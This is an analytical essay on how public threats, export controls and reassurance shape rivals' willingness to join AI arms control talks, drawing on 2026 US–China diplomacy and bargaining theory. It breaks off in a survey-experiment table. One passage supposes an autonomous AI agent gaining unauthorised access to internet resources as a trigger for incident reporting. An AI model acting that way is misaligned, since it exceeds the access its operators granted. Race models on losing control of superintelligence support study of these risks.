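# How a state's public posture affects rivals' willingness to join AI arms control negotiations

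## What posture is, and what a rival decides when it is invited to talks

Governments usually keep competing with a rival while asking it to negotiate limits on a dangerous technology, so the rival hears threats, complaints and compliments along with the invitation. The Trump administration faced this problem in November 2026, in the days before President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. His advisers disagreed about whether to tighten American limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was preparing to discuss AI risks with a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Trump told reporters that one view was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to "do what you have to do". The Commerce Department issued the tighter rule on 16 November, hours before Bessent left for Asia, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A divided Trump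 team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether public pressure makes a rival government more or less willing to talk. Some think rivals negotiate only under pressure. Others think pressure mostly convinces a rival that its opponent wants to weaken it and would use talks to do so. Both sides can cite supporting cases, which is part of why the debate is hard to settle.

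### The parts of a posture

A state's public posture is what it says and visibly does towards a rival. The state adopting the posture is the sender, and the rival whose decision it may affect is the target. Tone is the least binding part of a posture, because a president can praise his counterpart one day and accuse him of cheating the next without committing to anything. A public demand commits him more, since people at home will notice if he drops it, and a threat adds a penalty for refusal. Reassurance is words or acts meant to convince the target that nobody will exploit it if it cooperates. Public measures differ from these because they change the target's situation whatever anyone says about them. The most important ones in the AI rivalry are export controls, the American limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

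The parts of a state's public posture can conflict, as they did in Shenzhen. Trump called Xi "my friend" three days after the chip rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week that the Chinese readout (a government's published summary of a diplomatic meeting) included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Classifying either government as simply hostile or simply friendly that week would miss much of its conduct.

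A sender's officials also sometimes disagree in public. Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had for months failed to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump defended his commerce secretary by saying that quicker action might have caused "a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. The target has to decide whose posture it is seeing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, thought that officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration and therefore had a reason to stay close to the president. No Chinese official confirmed this. If she is right, a hard measure led the target to behave more warmly towards the sender's leader, which neither camp in Washington had publicly predicted.

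A state's statements to a rival also reach its domestic audience, meaning the citizens, elites and institutions that can reward or punish a leader for foreign policy choices. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers with that audience for backing down from a public commitment. American officials have said that export controls are not up for negotiation, so they would have to explain the reversal at home if they later traded chips for a safety agreement. The rival's leader has a domestic audience too, whether the country is a democracy or a one-party state. A concession that the leader could defend as his own idea may be indefensible once a foreign government has publicly demanded it.

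Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats or limited pressure, short of war, to get a rival to change course. Much harsh posture doesn't fit this definition, including insults, because nothing the target does can take an insult back. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, notes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that threats and promises have to be contingent, meaning the sender must show that it will act against the target if, and only if, the target does the thing in question. A control that stays in place whatever China does may slow China's AI industry, which is its stated purpose, but it gives China no reason to come to talks.

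### What there is to join

The classic account of arms control is Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*, published at the start of the 1960s. It describes the essence of arms control as recognising a common interest, and the possibility of cooperation, "even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". Jervis points out how odd this sounded at the time. Everyone could accept that Washington and Moscow shared some interests, but the book claimed they shared important ones in military policy, where common sense placed their sharpest conflict. AI arms control, in the same spirit, means states agreeing to limits, rules or notification duties on military AI or on the most capable AI systems.

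Very little AI arms control exists. The best-known example is one sentence from November 2024, in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It provides for no inspections or penalties. Jake Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that it took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser and has reason to rate the result highly, which makes his admission about the time it took more credible. He writes that China was sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general, and that agreeing would visibly distance Beijing from Moscow because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere.

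After Shenzhen, Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had extended the idea to conventional force, and that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Reuters reported the interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a broader and vaguer phrase.

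Incident notification is the next step up. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents to each other, and VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked specialists what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds differ widely, so a government could sincerely support a channel and still refuse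 to join one whose threshold it opposed.

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on training the most capable systems, which would require the most of both sides. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agenda for Bessent and He consisted of safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency line. Sullivan gives some of the reasons why training limits stay off such agendas. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is harder to count algorithms or work out everything each one can do. The same model may speed up medical research and help plan an attack. Developers in the United States are also competing private companies, so a president who wants to sign an agreement has to get their support.

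A lack of common concern does not explain the short list. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a line-by-line coding of 44 government and company documents from the two countries, in the original languages. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of AI risk except privacy. The study deliberately excluded international declarations, so the overlap appears in what each side tells its own public, not only in what it tells foreigners. The evidence is limited because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, relied on discussion among coders instead of a stronger, formal measure of reliability, and counted among their richest American sources a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Still, it suggests that the two countries have a shared interest that posture could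 help or hinder. This matters because a change of tone is unlikely to produce an agreement if a rival sees no gain in one.

### The decision, step by step

"Willingness to join" sounds like one choice. In practice a target makes several, and an observer can look for each of them separately.

| Step | What an observer can look for | Example from US–China talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to meet | A date, a place, two delegations | Geneva, 2024 |
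| Sending people with authority | The rank and mandate of the delegates | Bessent and He, 2026 |
| Discussing substance | Specific risks in the agenda or in later accounts | In Geneva the two sides identified critical areas of risk, by Sullivan's account |
| Accepting terms | A joint text, or readouts that match | The nuclear statement of November 2024 |
| Keeping them | Later conduct, so far as outsiders can see it | Hard to check for any rule on how a military uses software |

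The same posture can make one decision on this list more likely and another less likely. A new chip restriction might bring the targeted state to talks sooner, because it wants relief, but then make it less willing to sign, because its leader would seem to be acting under duress. A warm summit makes the next meeting easy to arrange but may leave the delegates with no pressing reason to settle anything. These are conjectures, but they show why two careful observers can disagree about whether an approach worked if one counts meetings and the other counts commitments. The Geneva session could be judged either way. Sullivan concedes that it produced no significant results but still calls it an important step because it was the first of its kind.

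Attendance can also mislead because a government may accept an invitation in order to talk about something else. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials would "certainly" bring up export controls, even if the Americans said these were off the table. If a delegation comes to discuss chip exports, its attendance shows little about its interest in arms control.

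### Two views of firmness

Jervis set out the standard version of the old debate about pressure in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on the book, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compare the two positions. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from concessions. One state gives way, hoping the other will behave better, but the other concludes that its threats worked, makes more of them, and may then disregard the first state's warnings when it finally stands firm. In the spiral model, conflict comes from punishment. One state punishes another, hoping it will behave better, but the other becomes angry or frightened and acts more aggressively. The first then decides that the punishment was too mild and adds to it, and two governments with small differences can end up close to war.

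The deterrence view rests on a calculation. In Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, one actor deters another by convincing it that the punishment it can expect outweighs the value of what it wants to do. The expected punishment has two components, the cost of the penalty (call it c) and the probability that the sender will inflict it (p). Applied to talks, the act to discourage is staying away. If staying away is worth v to the target, pressure seems to work when v is smaller than p × c. But the target also has to ask how likely the same penalty is if it comes to the table. Call that probability q. Then it comes only if

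v < (p − q) × c.

If the penalty will be imposed whatever the target does, p equals q, the right-hand side is zero, and making the penalty more severe will not help. The same terms can express the spiral view, in which a threat raises p, as the sender intends, but also raises v, because giving way now looks like submission, and q, because a state that makes such threats looks likely to go on punishing. These quantities are all the target's estimates, and the sender can only guess at them.

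In Jervis's account, governments know that other states' intentions are hard to read but assume that their own are obvious. In 1907 and 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to help him by restraining the Japanese. The British decided instead that the United States needed a warning, and became less willing to cooperate against Japan. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe how the same mistake feeds a spiral. A government believes that circumstances forced its own harsh acts and assumes that the other side knows this, so it mistakes the other side's anger for unprovoked malice or a bluff.

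Which model fits better depends on the states involved and what is being conceded. Firmness is safer against a state that knows its aims go beyond those it declares, since it will read any concession as weakness. It is riskier against a state that considers its own claims legitimate, even if they are not. Conceding to a strong state is more dangerous than conceding to a weak one, because the strong state is more likely to think its threats produced the concession. Concessions are also more dangerous when they increase the target's power to demand more. In US–China diplomacy, for example, advanced chips would add to a rival's capabilities, while a duty to report accidents would give it little beyond information. Both models were developed to explain how wars start. Extending them to explain who attends a negotiation is plausible, but the stakes of declining a meeting are smaller, and a target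 can reverse that decision a month later.

### Why cause is hard to show

Comparing how rivals respond to harsh and mild invitations to arms talks could be badly misleading, because states speak harshly when they already expect a refusal. In a hypothetical set of 100 invitations, 50 go to rivals inclined to talk, who accept 80 per cent of the time regardless of tone, and 50 go to disinclined rivals, who accept 20 per cent of the time regardless of tone. The sender can roughly tell which is which, and it speaks harshly in 40 of the disinclined cases and 10 of the inclined ones. Harsh invitations then succeed 16 times in 50 and mild ones 34 times in 50, so harshness appears to roughly halve the chance of talks even though it has no effect. The bias can also run the other way if governments threaten only the rivals they expect to give in.

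Harsh words also tend to come with harsh measures, so their effects are hard to separate. If China had refused to discuss AI after 16 November, nobody could have told from that case alone whether the chip rule, the public quarrel in Washington or the talk of "winning" the AI race had deterred it. China did not refuse, but its reasons are just as hard to identify. It may have agreed to talk despite the rule, because of it, or because Xi had an Asia-Pacific summit to host.

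A third factor may affect both a state's posture and its rival's willingness to negotiate. Arms control between Washington and Moscow made its greatest progress just as the Soviet system was liberalising under Mikhail Gorbachev, and Jervis credits those internal changes more than intellectual ingenuity or shifts in the balance of power. Almost any tone an American president took in those years could have appeared to work. Claims about reputation have a similar problem. After the American defeat in Vietnam, the Soviet Union took several steps against American interests and European allies voiced doubts about American promises. Local conditions or growing Soviet power, rather than a loss of credibility, could explain these events, and Jervis saw no sharp break with the years before the defeat. A claim about posture also depends on showing what the target believed, and Levy (1983), in *Misperception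 and the Causes of War*, treats both identifying a misperception and assessing its effect as methodological problems.

No single kind of evidence solves all of these problems. Formal theory can show whether an argument about threats and audiences is consistent and what it assumes, but not how often those assumptions are true. Experiments deal with selection directly because the researcher randomly assigns who reads the harsh message, though the readers are mostly members of the public answering a survey, not national leaders. Cold War history has real leaders, high stakes and open archives, but there are few cases and each has many causes. The attempts to bring China into nuclear arms control involve the relevant rival, but concern nuclear weapons rather than AI. The record of AI talks since 2023 is the only direct evidence. It is short, and much of it consists of what each government chose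 to publish. What officials and analysts say about the other side's statements comes closest to showing how the target perceives them, although these speakers also have an audience in mind.

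## Theory: how public statements change what leaders can accept

A president can threaten any penalty if a rival refuses to negotiate, and because the rival knows this, it may not believe him. Most formal theory about public threats concerns what would make the rival believe them. The models reduce two governments to a few payoffs and a few things each does not know about the other. Most describe crises in which the alternative to a settlement is war, so they don't fit AI talks exactly. They are still useful because each shows which assumption must hold for a public statement to help or hurt.

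### Commitments that bind the speaker

The usual view is that a leader becomes believable by making it damaging for himself to back down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer for staying in and each hopes the other will leave first. At any moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, a penalty from his domestic audience that grows as the public confrontation goes on. Neither leader knows at the start whether the other would rather fight than concede.

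Public escalation separates leaders who are willing to fight from those who aren't. A leader who cares little about the issue expects to back down eventually, and doing so after a public threat would damage him politically, so he gives way early or never makes the threat. The longer a leader holds out, the more likely it is that he would fight. Public threats can also change which outcome he prefers. If conceding an issue would lose him 2 and fighting would lose him 5, he prefers to concede. But once he has staked political standing worth 4, conceding would lose him 6, and he prefers to fight. Snyder and Borghard (2011) call this effect "lock-in" in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, a critical study of the theory. If one side locks in and the other sees it in time, the other gives way. If both lock in before either has learned how determined its opponent is, they can go to war over something that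 neither thought worth a war at the outset.

In Fearon's model, the publicly known military balance has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both governments took it into account beforehand. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and Fearon expected this to favour democracies. Snyder and Borghard note that later scholars extended the argument to authoritarian leaders who answer to domestic elites, so a one-party state may also be able to make public commitments that are hard for it to abandon.

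*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares tying one's hands in this way with sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by making a public commitment, which harms him only if he breaks it. He sinks costs by spending money upfront that he can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though that carries a higher risk of war.

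Real measures often have more than one effect. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning. When he included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible again. Export controls are similar. They cost American firms sales whatever China does, and they also affect how strong each side will be in a long competition, so a Chinese official has good reason to treat them as more than a message.

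Suppose an American president announces that China will face new chip restrictions unless it lets foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories. Fearon's argument implies that China should take this more seriously than a hint from an unnamed official, because the president would look weak if he dropped the threat. But the announcement also makes it harder for him to accept a smaller agreement. If China offered only to report serious accidents, he might have welcomed the offer before the announcement, but now he would have to explain at home why he had settled for so little. The crisis model cannot show how much harder it becomes to accept a smaller agreement, because the leaders in it can win, lose or fight but cannot compromise.

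A statement can be informative even if nobody at home would punish the speaker for dropping it. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down. If it comes to believe that the speaker is hostile, it can build arms, look for new allies or strike first. These reactions hurt the speaker, so a government has some reason not to sound hostile unless it has something to gain by it, and "cheap talk" can therefore change what its adversary believes. This theory is hard to apply to attendance at AI talks, because a state that concludes from a speech that a rival means to hold it back may spend more on its own chips whether or not it also sends a delegation.

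### Demands made before the talks begin

In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) studied leaders who can compromise. Before the talks, each negotiator can publicly tell constituents what he will obtain, and he suffers politically at home if he returns with less. This public commitment gives him leverage, because the other side knows he cannot easily accept less and may prefer giving him more to having no deal.

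Making a high public demand works well for a leader whose counterpart would suffer much less than he would for breaking a promise. When both would suffer about equally, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by making a high demand whatever the other does, so both make one, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. If two governments were dividing ten units of benefit and each had publicly demanded seven, any agreement would fall four units short of their combined demands, and one or both leaders would suffer for the shortfall. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this dilemma as a reason to negotiate in secret.

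If Chinese officials answered the American refusal to negotiate over export controls by publicly promising to agree to nothing on AI until the controls are lifted, the two governments would have made incompatible promises to their own people. In the model, talks could still produce a deal, but at least one leader would be punished for it at home. It seems reasonable to add that a leader who expects this punishment may decide not to start talks. It is hard to tell whether the two leaders would face similar enough punishment to create the trap, because an American president faces Congress and elections, while a Chinese leader faces party elites and a nationalist public whose anger he can partly control.

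### Threats in public and in private

The target can also suffer political damage at home from a deal, and the sender may increase that damage without meaning to. Suppose that a deal on AI is worth 3 to the target and that refusing it means a loss of 1. Accepting also does domestic damage, d, because some people at home will see it as giving in to a foreign power. The target accepts if 3 − d is at least −1, that is, if d is no more than 4. The sender then makes a public threat that raises the loss from refusing to 2. The target would now accept with d as high as 5, but d rises to 6 because a deal signed under an open threat looks like surrender. Accepting is now worth −3 and refusing −2, so a target that would have accepted before the threat now refuses.

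A threat makes agreement more attractive only if it adds more to the cost of refusing than to the cost of accepting. Senders can easily overlook the added cost of accepting, d, because the target's leader bears it at home. Snyder and Borghard would not count d as an audience cost, because the target may have promised nothing. They argue that publics care about national honour whether or not their leader has issued a threat. This makes the sender's problem worse, because yielding can humiliate a target that has made no commitment.

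Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modeled this by giving both the sender and the target of a threat a domestic audience. He found that a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, although the target has less reason to believe it. Secrecy protects a leader who gives way, so a less credible threat can succeed. The earlier illustration, with slightly different numbers, shows how. Suppose that a deal has a domestic cost of 4.4 if nobody has threatened the target in public. The sender privately threatens to raise the penalty from 1 to 2, and the target thinks there is an even chance that the threat is real.

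| What the sender does | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Target's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no threat | 3 − 4.4 = −1.4 | −1 | Refuses |
| Threatens in private | 3 − 4.4 = −1.4 | −1.5 | Accepts |
| Threatens in public | 3 − 6 = −3 | −2 | Refuses |

Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over the Alaska-Canada boundary, in which Britain represented Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that he was ready to impose the American line if arbitration failed. The British member of the tribunal then sided with the Americans, and his government never had to yield to a public ultimatum.

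There is some larger-scale evidence that governments pay attention to private messages. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 to see what changed the White House's estimates of Soviet resolve. Actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were noisier. The larger effect of private statements is the opposite of what a simple version of the audience-cost argument would predict. However, the study covers only one crisis, and it measures what American officials thought of Soviet determination, not what they would agree to.

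Governments in the AI rivalry can rely only partly on secrecy. A government has to tell chip companies about a new restriction before they can obey it, and a listed company may then have to tell its investors. But the government can keep private both the warning that comes before the restriction and the demand attached to it. If it withholds the restriction because its rival agreed to talk, neither country's public needs to learn that there was a threat.

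### The objection that leaders avoid clear commitments

Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises. They reviewed histories of crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any evidence of the mechanism. They argue that leaders almost always try to keep their options open. They rely partly on an older study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat in twentieth-century crises that committed its maker to anything he was not already committed to. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of a particular military response. Leaders who issued plain ultimatums had nearly always already decided to fight.

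A leader who makes a vague threat can avoid carrying it out in several ways. He can say that the opponent's act was not the kind he had warned about, or that a concession on some other issue has made action unnecessary. He can also take a minor step and call it the promised punishment. According to Snyder and Diesing, opponents sometimes helped leaders do this. Leaders may be vague out of caution, but also because they make threats partly to find out how much risk the other side will run, and they would be foolish to commit themselves before they know.

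Snyder and Borghard also object that citizens mostly judge whether a policy turned out well, and care less about whether it matched an earlier speech. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When the public did punish a leader, it had usually wanted a hard line from the start, so it is hard to tell whether it was punishing inconsistency or softness. Finally, authoritarian governments threatened by democracies do not seem to reason about the speaker's domestic troubles as the theory requires.

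The main reply is that the absence of punished leaders proves little. If audience costs are large, sensible leaders will avoid threats they might have to abandon, and nobody will observe the punishment. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) recall that the political scientist Kenneth Schultz called such costs the "dark matter" of the field. They tried to estimate the costs indirectly by fitting a model of repeated crises to data. In their model, a leader may accept a large audience cost today if he expects the peace that follows to last. Survey experiments offer another way around the problem, since researchers can show citizens an empty threat that a careful leader would never make.

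This reply answers the objection about missing punishments better than the one about leaders' motives. If the selection argument is right, leaders should worry in advance about being caught in a bluff, but Snyder and Borghard looked for evidence of this and rarely found it. They accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think leaders do so because empty threats make bad policy. The disagreement matters less for AI talks than it may seem to, because on either account a leader is freer to accept a smaller concession after making a vague public demand than after making a precise one. Precise commitments may also be more common in technology policy than in military crises, because a leader who says that a certain chip will not go to China isn't risking a war.

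### Trust and costly reassurance

A government can also refuse to cooperate because it expects the other side to cheat. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Andrew Kydd (2005) treats this expectation as a belief about the other side's preferences. He defines a trustworthy state as one that would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Two trustworthy states can still end up in an arms race if each thinks the other is probably untrustworthy.

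Suppose, as an illustration, that two states are deciding whether to observe a limit on AI. If both observe it, each gets 4. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 3, and the one it exploits gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 2. Let t be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will comply. Complying is worth 4t on average. Cheating is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + t. Complying is at least as good when 4t ≥ 2 + t, which gives

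t ≥ 2/3.

Both states like mutual compliance best, but each will comply only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. A state that puts the probability at 75 per cent complies. If a hostile speech lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, it cheats, even though the payoffs have not changed. If better monitoring let an exploited state discover the cheating early and get 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one-half. This is one reason a duty to report accidents should be easier to join than a limit on training, because a state loses less if it alone honours the duty.

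Friendly words do little to raise t if an exploiter would say the same thing. Kydd's answer is costly reassurance, a gesture that a trustworthy state is willing to make and an untrustworthy one isn't. Using the same payoffs, suppose the two states are cheating, at 2 each, and one of them could persuade the other to comply by making a gesture that reduces its own payoff by k. A trustworthy sender would go from 2 to 4 − k, so it would make the gesture if k is below 2. A sender that intends to exploit the other's compliance would get 3 − k, so it would make the gesture only if k is below 1. A gesture with k = 1.5 therefore separates them. A gesture with k = 0.5 is no evidence of trustworthiness, because an exploiter would make it too, and if k is 3, even a trustworthy state won't make it.

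Such gestures can also fail if the target does not notice them, misjudges how much the sender gave up, or pays more attention to government statements that point the other way. A sacrifice can also reveal hostility. A state that gives up large export sales to slow a rival's AI industry shows that slowing that industry matters to it, and the rival may give this more weight than an invitation that required no sacrifice.

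### What could be a costly signal in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines which AI statements and acts meet this standard. It uses four kinds of cost, the first two from Fearon.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
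| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Licensing and registration rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later benefits can offset them | Research on models whose workings people can interpret, work on shared standards |

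Companies can send such signals too. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give the example of Anthropic holding back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic gave up an early position in the market, so the delay was stronger evidence of its willingness to avoid a hurried release than a statement of principle would have been. A rival government might still learn little from the delay about Washington's intentions, because one firm's restraint does not bind other firms.

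The examples in the table differ in how well they would separate an honest state from a cheat. A testing facility costs about the same to build whether or not its owner plans to ignore the results. Chip accounting is a greater sacrifice for a government that hopes to train a powerful model in secret than for one that doesn't, which makes it the better signal by Kydd's standard. It is also more intrusive, and governments may resist it for reasons unrelated to cheating. A public policy statement carries a risk for the state that makes it only if somebody can punish that state for breaking it. If Sullivan is right that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons distanced Beijing from Moscow, China gave something up to make it, which is a reason to think it meant more than its single sentence suggests.

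### Whether rivals match hardness or yield to it

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, studied how a hawkish public message affects two leaders who each choose between a hard and a soft line. The message comes from a third party, an "extremist" who knows something about one leader's preferences and wants to influence what both do. In the AI rivalry, this could be a minister or legislator with stronger views than the president's.

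The result depends on why leaders take a hard line. If toughness is worth more as protection against a tough rival than as a way to exploit a soft one, the leaders' actions are strategic complements, meaning each wants to match what he expects from the other. A hawkish extremist can then cause conflict just by speaking, because each leader hears the message, expects the other to harden, and hardens in response. If toughness is worth more against a soft rival, the actions are strategic substitutes, and each leader yields when he expects the other to be tough. The hawk then has no influence, because he wants the rival to think his own country is tough whether or not it is, and so the rival has no reason to believe him. A dovish extremist can have an effect in this case, but his message softens one side and hardens the other.

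An AI race could be of either kind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a series of tables to set out the payoffs in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. It starts with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. It then lowers the value of a race in which both sides take part, because of its dangers, and then the value of winning alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A note adds that human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory, and the last row below assigns an illustrative number to that possibility. The two right-hand columns show how much a state gains by racing instead of holding back.

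| View of the race | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Gain from racing if rival holds back | Gain from racing if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A shared race is worse than losing | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

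In the first and third rows, the last column is larger than the one before it, so a state has more reason to race when its rival does, and hawkish talk is dangerous. In the bottom row, a state has less reason to race when its rival does, and the rival's determination could make it give way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show only the order of preference, so the tie in the second row means little. They conclude from the third row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is not strictly dominant, but on those numbers it still never does worse than holding back. If cooperation has benefits of its own, as they also claim, those would make it the better choice.

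*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, gives a fuller model for superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Each of two states either races or pauses. A racing state gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system and ruining both countries. The harm from that outcome, C, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, which is set at 1. Each state then has two thresholds for pausing, one for when its rival pauses and another for when its rival races.

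If the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that the technology is possible, the model's thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between the thresholds, each state does what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this range the Trust world, and here a public message that changes expectations could determine whether the states pause or race. Outside this range, neither reassuring nor hostile statements would be enough to change what either state does.

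In this model, a rival's decision to race never persuades a state to pause, largely because the model treats a second racer as adding little danger. When two states are evenly matched, the chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent if one races and 15 per cent if both do, and the second racer gains a much better chance of winning. If a shared race also made war likely, or left neither side time for safety work, the second racer would add far more risk, and yielding would become more plausible. The case for matching a rival is therefore stronger than the case for yielding in these models, but it depends on leaders fearing defeat more than a race that both sides run badly.

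Posture can also shift the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues include hostility between the states in their measure of the winner's advantage. Reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that talks publicly about dominating whoever comes second gives its rival a reason to use the higher figures. However, the model assumes that C is fixed and known to both states, while real leaders may disagree about it widely. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe.

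Reassurance helps less when one state is well ahead. The leading state may then pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the trailing state races for a small chance of overtaking it. The trailing state would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped, so its decision does not depend on mistrust. To change that decision, the leader would have to convince the trailing state that losing control of the technology is worse than it thinks, or offer it a share of the benefits.

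## Experiments on threats: when pressure hardens the target

Political scientists use survey experiments to test whether citizens would punish a leader for giving way to a foreign threat. They write several versions of a story about an international dispute, give each respondent one version at random, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in the historical record, but respondents can favour war without having to fight in it, so their answers may not match how they would react to a real threat.

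### What an empty threat costs the leader who made it

The standard design comes from Michael Tomz (2007), who tested whether audience costs exist in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes one version, given to a random sample of 1,127 American adults in 2004. Everyone read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. In half the stories the president stayed out, and in the other half he threatened the invader and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both, so respondents who cared only about the result had no reason to answer differently.

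After the empty threat, 49 per cent of respondents disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, against 33 per cent when he had stayed out, a difference of 16 percentage points with a plausible range of 10 to 22. Tomz also randomly varied the invader's strength, motives and form of government, along with the danger to American interests, so that no single detail could account for the result. In his other experiments, the penalty for backing down was larger when the president had escalated further. Tomz found the penalty throughout the population, especially among politically active citizens.

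Tomz's results are good evidence against the view that citizens judge only how a crisis turns out. They don't show that a president would rather carry out a threat than abandon it, because fighting has political costs too. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the political costs of fighting with those of backing down. They used two large experiments to measure presidential approval for every crisis outcome, including war. Presidents did well when they won concessions, which helps explain why a leader who expects a rival to yield would make his demand in public.

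A president who dropped a threat of new chip restrictions would probably face a smaller penalty than Tomz measured, since few voters follow chip rules as closely as they would an invasion. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if citizens dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it.

### Whether harm makes the target give way

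*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) studies how targets react to threats and force. In many historical cases, threats and force seem to have strengthened the target's resolve, meaning its determination to resist, even though making resistance more painful ought to weaken it. The paper calls this effect provocation. For example, American support for war jumped after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. But this case is hard to interpret, because Americans may have been willing all along to fight over Japanese expansion and had no need to until the attack.

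In February 2016 the researchers recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All participants read that the United States claimed the right to operate its military in the East China Sea and that China wanted to restrict its access. Four-fifths of them also read about one of four incidents, and the rest read about none. The researchers then asked how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

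| What respondents read | Would use force | Would accept some economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 40% | 57% |
| China shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 64% | 66% |
| A Chinese and an American plane nearly collide | 46% | 58% |
| The planes collide and the American pilot dies | 58% | 66% |
| An American pilot dies in a storm | No detectable change from the first row | No detectable change from the first row |

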